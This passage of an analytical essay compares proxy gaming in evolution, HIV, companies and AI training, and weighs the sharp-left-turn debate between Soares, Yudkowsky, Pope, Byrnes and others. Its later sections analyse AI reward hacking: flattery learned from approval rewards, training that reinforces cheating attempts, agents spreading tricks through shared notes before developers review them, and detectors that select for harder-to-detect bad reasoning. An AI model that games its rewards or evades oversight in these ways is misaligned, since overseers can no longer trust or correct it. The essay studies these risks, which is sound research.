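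Suppose that in a society where people drink heavily, those with a protective variant have 2.1 surviving children on average and those without it have 2.0. The advantage is 5 per cent, so the variant's frequency could rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent in about 2,300 years. Now suppose people without it learn to avoid alcohol, or the law makes alcohol hard to get, and their average rises to 2.08. The advantage falls to about 1 per cent, and the same change takes about 11,500 years. Self-control and law limit the damage far sooner than genes could, but they also remove most of the pressure for a genetic correction. Learning to drink creates that pressure, because in a society without alcohol the variant might make no difference, and selection could not favour it.

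Selection can also make learners faster. In one simulation, artificial neural networks learned to match items such as a canary with their attributes. Each network trained briefly before it was scored, and the best scorers passed on their pre-training weights with small random changes. After 4,000 generations, untrained networks were no better at the task than those in the first generation, but they needed only 148 rounds of training to master it, compared with about 1,600 for networks that had not evolved this way. Faster learning was useful here because the networks were scored on the same task they learned. If animals evolve in a similar way, they may also become quicker at finding ways to get a reward without the benefit. Discovery time would then fall while generation length stayed the same, so the speed ratio would rise.

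### Viruses that adapt to one host

Biologists have measured change at both levels in viruses, which evolve inside each infected person and as they spread through a population. Spreading to new hosts corresponds to the goal, and success inside the current host is only a proxy for it. Bruce Levin and James Bull argued in 1994 that what they called short-sighted evolution makes some diseases severe. Bacteria that can cause meningitis, for example, usually live harmlessly in the nose and throat. Lineages that invade the fluid around the brain escape their competitors but can almost never reach another person.

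Much of the change that HIV undergoes within a person appears not to be passed on, so the virus may avoid some of this problem even though infections last for years and it mutates quickly. If all the change were passed on, HIV should change at about the same rate across the epidemic as it does within a person. Lythgoe and Fraser (2012), in *New insights into the evolutionary rate of HIV-1*, start from the finding that it changes considerably faster within people. *The Genealogical Population Dynamics of HIV-1 in a Large Transmission Chain* reports that the rate within people is four to five times as high for complete genomes of subtype B and about twice as high for those of subtype C. For one region of the subtype B genome, it was only 1.6 times as high. If the rate within people is four times as high, about three-quarters of the change that builds up there never becomes part of the lineages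 that spread. At 1.6 times, the share is under 40 per cent.

Lythgoe and Fraser considered three explanations. The pressures on the virus may change during an infection, or mutations that helped in one person may often reverse in the next. They thought the main cause was probably the third, which they call "store and retrieve". HIV can lie dormant for years in long-lived immune cells. A copy stored early in the infection has undergone little of the evolution since, so it stays close to the virus that first infected the person. If people mostly pass on copies like these, much of the short-sighted adaptation is lost when the host dies.

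Storage may also slow evolution within the host directly. *Effect of the Latent Reservoir on the Evolution of HIV* models a virus with a reservoir of dormant copies. Without the reservoir, very virulent strains should win inside each host and come to dominate. With a large enough reservoir, evolution within the host is so slow that the virus can settle at the intermediate virulence that spreads best. This remedy differs from quicker review because it slows the lower level instead of speeding up competition between hosts. It works only if the reservoir is large compared with the active virus. At the low end of estimates of its real size, the reservoir made almost no difference in the model.

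*Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* gives further reasons for caution. People do transmit mutants that have evolved to escape the immune system, and some of these have spread through whole populations, so storage does not filter out everything that evolves within a host. Storage would also slow down useful change, but HIV seems to have adapted quickly to spreading among humans, which is hard to explain if most of the copies people pass on are old.

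## Evidence from organisations: does reviewing more often stop gaming?

A company can decide to review its staff every month instead of every year, whereas a species cannot shorten its generations to keep up with what its members learn. Regulators can also change how often companies must report. When they change it for only some companies, researchers can compare the two groups.

### Gaming within the review period

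American manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year than in the middle, and less at the beginning, even after allowing for the calendar business cycle. Salespeople and executives often earn extra for reaching a yearly target, so they have reason to speed up sales before the deadline. Price changes over the fiscal year also fit this explanation.

The pattern has other possible causes. Firms choose when their fiscal year ends, and many pick a date that suits their trade. Retailers often close their books in January, when inventory is low after Christmas. A late rush also isn't always gaming. If a salesperson makes extra calls in December and wins customers who would never have bought, the company gains. But at one contact lens manufacturer, salespeople worked less early in each pay cycle, so part of the late effort may only have made up for that.

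Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured what such timing cost a leading vendor of business software. The vendor paid an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 2 per cent on the first $1 million and 10 per cent after that. A salesperson who has reached $1 million would earn $50,000 on a $500,000 deal if it closed now, but only $10,000 if it closed next quarter, when she starts again from zero. She would therefore be better off offering a 30 per cent discount to close it now, which would earn her $35,000 and cost the company $150,000.

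Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. The vendor was already counting sales every quarter. A monthly count would have given its staff twelve deadlines a year to exploit instead of four, though with less money at stake each time.

Public agencies can game their reports in the same way. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied American job-training agencies that earned awards for their trainees' results and had some freedom over when to report them. Suppose an agency needs 60 per cent of the trainees it reports this year to have jobs, and 55 of its 100 trainees have found work. It fails if it reports everyone, but if it holds ten of the jobless trainees back until next year,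 its rate is 55 out of 90, or 61 per cent, and it passes.

This practice could be harmless bookkeeping, so Courty and Marschke asked whether it took time and resources away from useful work. Using data from 1987 to 1989, they found that it harmed the organisation's true goal.

The managers who review salespeople have their own quotas and deadlines to meet. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used records from 244 firms that processed their sales pay through the same online service. A sales manager who is just short of a quota has a reason to keep a poor performer, perhaps because losing even a bad salesperson would reduce sales that quarter. The manager also has a reason to lower that person's quota. Benson estimated that managers' interest in their own quotas explained 13 to 15 per cent of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas. The proxy cascade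 relies on middle managers to stop gaming before the market has to, but some of these managers were gaming too. Having them review their staff more often would not have changed their incentives.

### Three ways to "review more often"

A manager who wants to tighten his reviews could make any of three changes, and they work differently.

The manager could check the salesperson's call count every month instead of every year. He could also average over the whole period. If he judges her by the calls she makes on the last Friday of each quarter, she only needs to be busy on those four days, but an average over every working day would give her no particular day to prepare for. Or he could change the rule more often, for example by excluding calls under five minutes as soon as he notices that she is cutting calls short.

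The speed ratio depends on the time between corrections, so measuring more often improves it only if the manager acts on what he reads. If he checks the call count every day but never changes what counts as a call, short calls will still look like good performance to him.

### Snapshots and averages

Banks show the difference between measuring more often and averaging. Regulators limit how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. Suppose a bank owes 100 on an ordinary day but pays its debts down to 80 whenever it has to report, and then borrows again the next day:

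| What the regulator uses | Days on which the bank cuts its debt, out of 90 | Debt the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| One figure at the end of the quarter | 1 | 80 |
| A figure at the end of each month | 3 | 80 |
| The average of all 90 days | 1 | 99.8 |

With monthly snapshots, the bank has to cut its debt three times as often, but the regulator's figure is just as misleading. If the regulator uses an average instead, a one-day cut barely changes the figure. To report 80, the bank would have to owe 80 on average, which is what the regulator wanted.

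In the American repo market, banks borrow for short periods against securities. Many European banks reported this borrowing as it stood on the last day of the quarter, while American banks had to report averages. The economist Benjamin Munyan examined daily transactions from 2008 onwards and found that non-American banks cut their borrowing in one large part of this market by an average of about $170 billion at every quarter-end. This fits the idea that banks game their reports less when they must report averages instead of a single day's figure. European and American banks differ in other ways, however, so a stronger test would follow the same banks before and after their regulator switched from one method to the other.

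Averaging removes only the gain from moving things around within the period, so, like linear pay, it does nothing to stop invented sales.

### Known dates and random ones

Frequent measurement can fail when people know the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou studied American air-quality monitors that ran once every six days. Satellite readings, which also covered the days in between, showed that the air was significantly worse when the monitors were off. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the temporary improvement.

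Six days is far shorter than the year between annual reviews. But a polluter that cuts its emissions only on monitored days leaves nothing for the monitors to catch, whereas in the toy model of tricks and reviews, a review has some chance of catching whatever trick the salesperson is using. Running the monitors every three days would reduce the share of unwatched days from five-sixths to two-thirds, but it would give no one a reason to pollute less on the remaining unwatched days.

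Random inspection deals with this without extra checks. Suppose a factory saves £100 for every day it runs without its filters, and the regulator can afford to inspect one day in six. On a fixed schedule, the factory switches its filters on for the inspection, and no fine, however large, affects the other five days. Now suppose the regulator rolls a die each morning and inspects if it lands on six, which averages the same number of visits. Every day without filters now carries a one-in-six risk of a fine, so the factory loses money on average by polluting if the fine is more than £600.

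*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), by Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz, models a firm whose effort affects its quality over time. The firm wants a good reputation, and a regulator can learn its quality only by paying for an inspection. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, inspections should come at random, with the same chance at every moment. If they followed a fixed schedule, a firm that had just passed could relax until the next one approached.

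If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed inspection dates are best. A second visit the day after the first would reveal very little, so it makes sense to wait until the old result is out of date. If the regulator wants both effort and information, the best policy mixes random and scheduled inspections.

Someone worried about gaming cares mostly about the firm's effort, which favours random checks. But these checks work only if an inspector can see the harm on the day, unlike the harm from a banker's bad loans, and the firm cannot hide it at short notice.

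### What happened when companies had to report more often

The largest body of evidence on measuring more often concerns company accounts. Investors want a company that will be valuable in the long run, but they judge its managers partly by reported profit, so profit is the proxy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required companies to report yearly from 1934, half-yearly from 1955 and quarterly from 1970.

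Many companies were ahead of these rules, because the New York Stock Exchange had asked its members for quarterly reports as early as 1929. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) uses this difference to study the years 1950 to 1970. It takes the change in investment at companies that had to start reporting more often and subtracts the change over the same years at companies whose reporting stayed the same, so a recession that hit both groups equally would not affect the result.

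Companies that had to report more often reduced their yearly investment in fixed assets, such as plant and machinery, by about 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of total assets. The reduction lasted at least five years. Average investment was about 9 per cent of assets, according to the finance publication CFO, so these companies cut their investment by roughly a sixth to a fifth.

Kraft and colleagues concluded that much of the fall in investment came from managers neglecting the long term. Managers sometimes waste money on expansion, and closer scrutiny might have stopped them, but then companies should have gone on producing as much with fewer assets. Instead, productivity and sales growth fell. The cuts also came mainly in industries where investments take a long time to pay off, and companies did not reduce assets that pay off sooner, such as inventories.

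Their conclusion depends on the assumption that investment in the two groups would have moved in parallel if the rules had not changed. This assumption is reasonable because investment had moved in parallel before the change, and the regulator or the exchange, not the companies, chose the timing. But the data are more than fifty years old and describe a move towards more frequent reports. Companies that have reported quarterly for decades might not start investing again if the rule were removed.

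### Why a short interval favours quick results

Suppose a manager can either buy a new machine or skip a year's maintenance. These are the effects on profit, in millions of dollars:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the machine | −4 | −4 | +6 | +6 | +4 |
| Skip the maintenance | +3 | +3 | −4 | −4 | −2 |

Buying the machine looks better than skipping maintenance in a yearly report. With quarterly reports, a manager who buys it has to explain two bad results before the first good one, while a manager who skips maintenance gets two good results first.

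More frequent figures do no harm by themselves, because patient investors could wait and add up the four quarters. In the theory that Kraft and colleagues use, the harm requires two further conditions. Managers must care about the share price in the short run, perhaps because they fear a takeover or dismissal, and investors must be unable to tell from outside which spending will pay off. Investors then cannot tell whether weak figures come from a good machine that needs time or from a bad manager, so the share price falls in either case.

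In this theory, investors expect managers to neglect slow projects and value the company accordingly, so managers gain nothing in the end. But if investors trusted managers to invest properly, any one manager could impress them by cutting a slow project and reporting a higher profit. Both sides would be better off without this short-sighted behaviour, but neither can stop it alone.

A review can come too soon as well as too late. A long interval between reviews gives people time to exploit a trick, but an interval shorter than honest work needs to show results penalises that work. If people can find a trick in a week but a good investment takes two years to show a profit, no single interval solves both problems when profit is the only measure.

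### Manipulation under quarterly reporting

Managers can also change how they run the business day to day. The European Union required quarterly statements from companies that had reported every six months. Ernstberger, Link and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that the companies that had to switch did more real activities manipulation, such as cutting optional spending and making more goods than they could sell.

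A company can raise its reported profit by making goods it doesn't sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of £1,000. If it makes and sells 100 units, it assigns £10 of those costs to each unit and deducts the full £1,000 from this period's profit. If it makes 200 units and still sells 100, it assigns only £5 to each and deducts £500. The other £500 stays in the accounts as part of the value of the unsold stock, so reported profit is £500 higher on the same sales.

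According to a summary by Ernstberger (2016), the companies' operating performance rose briefly after the manipulation and then fell. The effect was greater where investors put more pressure on the share price and where the quarterly statements were less informative.

Companies can influence the target as well as the result. According to the Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank, the travel company that owns Priceline beat the market's profit expectations 28 times in a row, partly by issuing frequent profit warnings, which lower expectations. In an older survey of 400 executives, 78 per cent said they would give up at least a little long-term value for smoother earnings.

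Not every study finds this kind of harm. Kraft and colleagues cite research that found no overall fall in investment in Britain. Quarterly statements there were mostly descriptive, and 94 per cent of the companies newly required to issue them gave no quarterly sales and earnings figures. Descriptions may create less pressure than profit figures do, so the British and American results do not necessarily conflict. In Singapore, researchers compared companies just above and just below the size at which quarterly reports became compulsory. They also found no sign of short-sighted investment, though smaller companies lost some value.

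Frequent reporting also has benefits. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) cites research on American companies from 1951 to 1973 which found that more frequent reporting reduced the cost of raising money from shareholders and narrowed the information gap between investors. Another cited study found that frequent disclosure helped shareholders stop managers from misusing company resources. More measurement may therefore discourage waste while encouraging managers to chase the next quarter's figure.

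### The American proposal to report less often

The SEC published these findings in a May 2026 proposal to let companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to their annual report. The proposal drew more than 5,000 comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). On 23 November, the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) still listed half-yearly reporting as a proposal and said final rules on the SEC's more advanced projects should follow in early 2027.

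Reducing short-termism is a secondary part of the SEC's case for less frequent reports. The SEC estimates that a company that switches to them would save about $198,000 a year in direct costs. It accepts that fewer reports might reduce the pressure for quick results, but considers them less likely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. It adds that executive pay and public earnings forecasts may matter more. The research group CCMR (2026) also doubts that less frequent reports would cure short-termism, which it attributes to a complex mix of market forces.

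The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) argues that with fewer reports, investors would spend more effort guessing how a company was doing and would watch short-term movements in its share price more closely, the opposite of what reformers hope for. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports four professors' view that the SEC has overstated the benefits of semi-annual reporting and understated the harms. In a letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), a group of academics supports letting companies choose how often to report, because no theory identifies one frequency that suits them all.

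The change might affect managers' incentives less than either side expects. Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, but many British companies still report every quarter because their investors want them to. American companies could also keep announcing quarterly earnings without filing the official report, and their managers would then face much the same test every three months as before. The academics' letter describes a study of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006. In about 80 per cent of cases, the company had already announced its earnings when it filed the official quarterly report, and share prices barely reacted to the filing.

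Researchers would also find it harder to learn from this change than from the earlier ones. The SEC imposed the new schedule in 1955 and 1970, but the proposal would let each company choose its own. If the companies that switched already had patient investors, they might invest more than others for that reason rather than because of the new schedule.

### Changing the rule

Researchers know much less about changing rules more often. The closest evidence comes from Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming*. It proposes comparing how closely a measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count towards rewards, in order to detect gaming that nobody can observe directly.

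In data from a public-sector organisation, Courty and Marschke found that the link between a performance measure and the organisation's goal weakened once the measure was rewarded, as Goodhart's law predicts. But the link can also weaken without gaming. If rewarding calls led every salesperson to make about the same number, the count would no longer show who sells more, even if nobody cut calls short to fit more in.

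Their result is a reason for managers to replace measures regularly, since a measure works best before people have learned to game it. It also suggests that people will learn to game each replacement, as on the proxy treadmill, though the test does not show how long that takes.

Frequent changes are also risky, because some will make things worse. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships. It tested whether people work harder to keep a bonus they already have than to earn the same bonus later, as behavioural economists had suggested. Some dealerships received the money in advance and had to return it if they missed their targets, while the others could earn the same amounts afterwards. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent, a loss of $45 million in four months. Pierce links the harm to stronger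 incentives for gaming.

The researchers could detect this because they had randomly chosen which dealerships got the new scheme. A manager who changed everyone's bonus every month would have no comparison group, and would often change the rule again before learning whether the last one had worked.

The studies bear on the three remedies as follows:

| Evidence | What it compares | Remedy it tests | Result |
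|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues | Less and more frequent company reports | Measuring more often | Less long-term investment |
| Ernstberger and colleagues | Half-yearly and quarterly statements | Measuring more often | More manipulation |
| Munyan | Banks using quarter-end figures and banks using averages | Averaging | Large quarter-end withdrawals by non-American banks |
| Zou | Days with monitors on and off | None directly, but it shows the weakness of known dates | Worse air on unmonitored days |
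| Courty and Marschke, *A General Test of Gaming* | A measure before and after it counts | Changing the rule, but not how often | The measure tracks the goal less well |
| Pierce | Bonuses paid before and after the work | Changing the rule once | Lower sales |

The studies of software sales, job-training agencies and sales managers test none of the three, because they show gaming under a given scheme without varying how the organisation reviewed it. No study in the table varied how often an organisation corrected its rules, which is what the speed ratio concerns. The poor results for quarterly reporting are therefore evidence against reading the same proxy more often, but they provide little evidence about whether faster correction would work.

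### Whether competition removed the gaming

None of these studies shows that competition between firms eliminates gaming. Larkin's vendor was a leader in its industry despite losing 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue to its own commission scheme. Larkin describes such schemes as common, so the vendor's rivals may have had the same weakness, in which case the loss would not have put it at a disadvantage.

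By contrast, the working paper *The real business effects of quarterly reporting* (2011) found that more frequent mandatory reporting had stronger effects in more competitive industries, and interpreted these effects as short-sighted management. This resembles Braganza's simulation, in which people's practices moved towards the proxy faster when competition was harsher. Managers with close rivals may worry most about a bad quarter.

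Comparing industries at one time does not show what happens to the manipulators later, as a defender of the cascade could point out. The European companies' performance did eventually fall, and a market might in time punish that, but their managers could manipulate several more quarterly reports before it did.

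## Whether AI training has the same mismatch as evolution

Natural selection may take thousands of years to change a taste, and a market may take years to punish a manager who manipulates reports. A training loop can change an AI model's weights many times a day. If gaming escapes correction mainly because correction is slow, it should be much easier to correct in AI training than in evolution. Some researchers still treat human evolution as their main warning about AI, while others think the comparison is wrong.

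### The argument from evolution

Selection favoured drives such as hunger and lust because they led people to have children, even without any wish to spread their genes. Contraception then let people satisfy their lust without having children.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares points out that people reached the Moon although selection never favoured good rocket engineers. He predicts that an AI system will likewise be able to master fields far outside its training, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. He calls this a *sharp left turn*. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts more weight on speed. Contraception and much other technology arrived too quickly for selection to respond, so many links between human drives and reproduction broke at about the same time.

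The corresponding worry about AI is that training may produce a model that searches for good plans and has its own objective. Programmers choose the loss, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that they cannot directly choose this inner objective. It only has to agree with the loss on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses human evolution as its famous example, and compares the problem to an image classifier that learned to call white animals dogs because that rule worked on its training pictures.

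In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell disputes the premise that evolution produced a mismatch in humans. He argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure, and that the fossil record shows no earlier species whose intelligence stopped it from reproducing. But we know of only one species with human-level intelligence, so the lack of earlier cases is weak evidence about how often such species die out. Most countries also now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations steady, so whether human intelligence counts as a success may depend on when we measure it.

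### Pope's reply

The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), accepts that human abilities grew suddenly but attributes this to a cause that AI training lacks.

In most species, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes. Pope conservatively assumes that a human brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.26 billion learning steps per person for each step of evolution.

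Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives into the next generation, that is about 126,000 learning steps, which is why Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, progress sped up because an enormous amount of learning that had been lost began to accumulate, not because human brains suddenly became much better at learning.

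Ordinary AI training does not waste learning in this way. It uses a method called gradient descent, in which each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope notes that new models use so much more computing power than old ones that reusing the old work would add comparatively little.

To reproduce evolution's situation, he says, developers would have to do all of the following:

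- deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose own loss makes no mention of human values;
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer training process;
- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from that outer process.

He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. It would also be inefficient. One method with an inner and an outer loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner loop as on the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's work.

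Pope has a separate answer to the example of contraception. A person today was born with genes similar to an ancient human's, but she learned in a world that already had contraceptives and ice cream. In AI terms, she is a new training run on different data rather than an old model moved to a new environment, so her behaviour is weak evidence of what a finished model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

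### Whether the pattern needs the same cause

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that Pope's conditions are much stricter than the danger requires. In his view, an inner learner that developers create by accident is as dangerous as one they create on purpose. It doesn't have to be a billion times stronger than the outer process, only better at whatever matters. The outer process can also be present but too weak to keep control.

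Mowshowitz's example of weak control is culture, which selection has never stopped acting on. Celibate religious communities, for instance, limited their own size because their members had no children. He argues that selection restrained such cultures better when culture changed slowly relative to human lifetimes, and that many more people now live in cultures that are bad at reproduction. His argument is close to the claim that gaming escapes correction when the lower level adapts much faster than the level that selects it. The example is only suggestive, though, because birth rates have also fallen for other reasons, such as lower child mortality.

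Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a sharp left turn with the *same causes* as the human one, not for every way AI could go wrong. His original wording supports this, but a list limited in that way cannot rule out gaming that has other causes.

They also disagree about whether the human case counts as evidence at all, which depends on how likely the human turn was without a cause that AI would share. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some general feature of learning systems causes sharp left turns, in AI as well as in evolution. If the human turn could not have happened without that feature, observing the turn raises the probability to 100 per cent. If culture would have caused the turn anyway, as Pope believes, the probability stays at 50 per cent. If the turn had an even chance of happening without the feature, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67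 per cent. Pope's conclusion that evolution provides *no* evidence therefore requires him to be nearly certain that culture would have caused the turn anyway.

### What culture changed

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that nobody understands the role of culture well enough for that. Many animals pass on information outside their genes, for example through parental teaching, chemical signals and, in beavers, dams. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two brain areas fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which could support a lot of imitation. Kulveit asks why, if monkeys already had such a way to pass on information, they had not made the huge gains that Pope says were available.

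He suggests that the decisive change may have come when ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, which started a second evolutionary process. That change might have depended on people stumbling on one particular idea rather than on how much they could pass on. Dams and chemical signals carry much less information than speech, so they are weak evidence against Pope, but the point about imitation is harder to dismiss. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on which innovation mattered most.

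Kulveit also remarks that evolution kept brains mostly in line with reproduction in every species except humans. Monkeys, like humans, take vast numbers of learning steps in each generation. If the number of steps determined whether gaming escapes correction, monkeys should have escaped selection's control too.

The speed ratio helps explain why they did not, because it counts new tricks rather than learning steps. Suppose one monkey in a thousand discovers, once in its life, a way to get a pleasure without the benefit. If the review interval is one generation, r is only about 0.001 for each monkey, and the trick dies with its inventor unless other monkeys copy it. If they do, most of the population may be using it within a few generations. Culture therefore not only speeds up learning but also lets each individual begin with the tricks that everyone before it found.

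### Counting the steps in AI training

Since Pope wrote his reply, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. A model can try one approach, detect that it has failed and try another, all without changing its weights. This brings back a second, faster level of adaptation, and critics have asked whether it also brings back the mismatch found in evolution.

Published settings give a rough idea of the gap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one of its smaller models made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total, per weight update. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) allowed about 30,000 tokens of context and 60 uses of outside tools per attempt.

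| Fast learner | Steps before it ends | What the slower process can use |
|---|---|---|
| A person, on Pope's assumptions | About 1.26 billion brain updates | Mainly how many offspring survive |
| One attempt in the DeepSeek training run | Up to 32,768 tokens | The reward and the full text of the attempt |
| One attempt by the tool-using agent | Up to about 30,000 tokens | The reward and the full text of the attempt |

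If we count each token as one brain update, the person takes about 38,000 times as many steps as one DeepSeek attempt, though the two are not equivalent. Unlike a newborn, the model also starts each attempt with a great deal of information about what people want already in its weights. Developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning itself, whereas selection cannot write what an animal saw into its genes. These differences support Pope's position, although MIRI warns that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

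The gap can be much larger after release, when a model's weights may stay fixed for months. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second would take nearly five months to write 1.26 billion tokens, and a thousand such agents would together take three and a half hours. Agents that share notes can build on each other's steps, whereas those that work separately and keep no notes resemble animals without culture.

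Researchers have also begun to build inner learners on purpose. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an outer loop of reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches a model to reflect on earlier attempts and adjust its strategy. The reward covers several attempts together, so the model can gain from exploring early on. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), models similarly learn from a transcript of their earlier attempts, with no change to their weights.

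Other systems do change weights during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) updates some of a model's weights as the model reads, while an outer loop learns the best starting point for those updates. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) comes closest to the inner learner that Pope thought no sensible developer would build. Its fast weights are trained on a loss for storing associations from the text, which makes no reference to human values, while its slow weights are trained on the task loss.

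This shows that developers will build a second level when it is useful, but it resembles evolution only in limited ways. During training, the outer loop adjusts the slow weights according to how well the inner updates serve the task, so it supervises the inner learner closely. The fast weights also return to their starting values after each sequence. A loss for remembering text does not obviously give a model an aim that conflicts with its user's.

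### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope overlooks much of what made humans powerful. Progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope's account of culture covers only the sharing.

Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can judge for themselves which ideas make sense. He calls this *autonomous learning*. AlphaZero also learned this way, by playing chess against itself, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Law, business and military strategy have no equivalent rules for judging success.

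When Byrnes wrote, he thought that publicly available language models largely lacked this combination. They could build on an idea within a conversation, but they did not revise their permanent knowledge when they found a mistake. He expected later systems to do so, and regarded that change as the real sharp left turn, even if it took years.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who corresponds to AI developers. Ev gives humans their drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and fentanyl, each of which satisfies some drive more directly than anything in her tests. Most people do not want to take fentanyl, but Byrnes thinks that as technology improves, culture as a whole tends to drift towards such shortcuts. The genes hardly change in this story, so the argument does not depend on how many steps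 evolution takes per generation. The argument requires only fixed rewards, learners that accumulate discoveries, and an absent overseer.

Developers can supervise AI systems in real time, and Byrnes accepts that this would make a big difference. But he doubts that people can stay involved at every step once the systems develop new ideas by themselves. Pope has rejected attempts to put programmers in evolution's place, because very different causes shape programmers' decisions. That is a fair objection to using the analogy to predict what programmers will do, but overseers who are absent for any reason will still miss new forms of gaming.

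*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes the common issue as *slack*, the room a learner has before the outer process corrects it. Measuring slack would not settle the whole dispute, because Soares and Yudkowsky could accept that developers can watch a model closely and still doubt that they would know how to respond to what they saw.

### Gaming without a sudden jump

Soares argues that AI abilities will grow suddenly and that good behaviour will not survive the change. Pope's case about wasted learning is mainly against the first claim. A salesperson can learn to game her bonus without any sudden gain in talent, so the claim that gaming escapes correction needs to be tested separately.

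Suppose developers reward a model when users approve of its answers. Both helpful answers and flattery win approval. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example and argues that current models have learned to pursue approval over what is good for users. Here the training loop keeps pace with the model. It corrects the model constantly, but towards the proxy, user approval, so more frequent updates would only teach flattery sooner.

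A change to the reward could stop the flattery, but only the developers can make that change. The speed ratio that matters is therefore between the developers and the training loop. Suppose the developers check for gaming every 500 weight updates, and training reinforces a new trick every 100 updates on average. Then r is 5, and in the earlier review model, gaming is present about 90 per cent of the time if checks catch half of tricks. If the developers check every 50 updates, the figure falls to about 44 per cent.

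Training keeps what the fast level discovers. Pope finds this reassuring, but it can also make gaming worse, because training keeps tricks along with skills. When an animal finds a trick, its offspring do not inherit it. But when one of 16 attempts at a question gets a high score by cheating and the other 15 fail, the next training update makes that kind of attempt more likely.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent to breeding, where someone chooses what to select for. Breeders can notice a bad result and change their method, which natural selection cannot do. But the hen breeder Muir produced birds that killed each other before he found a better proxy. Pope is right that developers have this advantage over evolution, but they benefit from it only if they notice the gaming and know what to change.

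### Learning that is discarded and learning that is stored

If a model loses everything it learned when a task ends, each new task starts from the behaviour that developers tested. Dormant copies of HIV similarly limit adaptation by preserving an earlier version of the virus. Forgetting helps less when tasks are longer. Suppose an agent needs two hours on average to find a trick and then uses it until the task ends. In 15-minute tasks it spends about 6 per cent of its time gaming. In eight-hour tasks it spends about 75 per cent.

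Agents that store what they learn no longer start each task afresh. For example, a company might run 1,000 short tasks a day, of which one on average leads an agent to a new trick. If the agents keep nothing, about 30 tasks involve the trick in a month. If they write what they learn into notes that all of them read, the first discovery comes after about a day, and the trick could affect some 29,000 tasks before a monthly review. The shared notes work as something like a culture, spreading the trick without making the agents any cleverer.

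*Meta-TTL* (2026) shows how a slower process can filter such lessons. Its inner loop rewrites an agent's standing instructions between attempts at a task. Its outer loop proposes changes to how the inner loop does this and keeps a change only if results improve on separate validation tasks. This should remove lessons that do not work, but if the validation score can be gamed, the outer loop would keep the lessons that game it.

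Stored learning also weakens Pope's answer about contraception. He argued that a modern person is a new training run, not a finished model in a new environment. A model that keeps learning after release is much more like that person, because it learns from data its developers did not choose. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents weight changes during use as a step towards continual learning and an alternative to training a model once and then deploying it.

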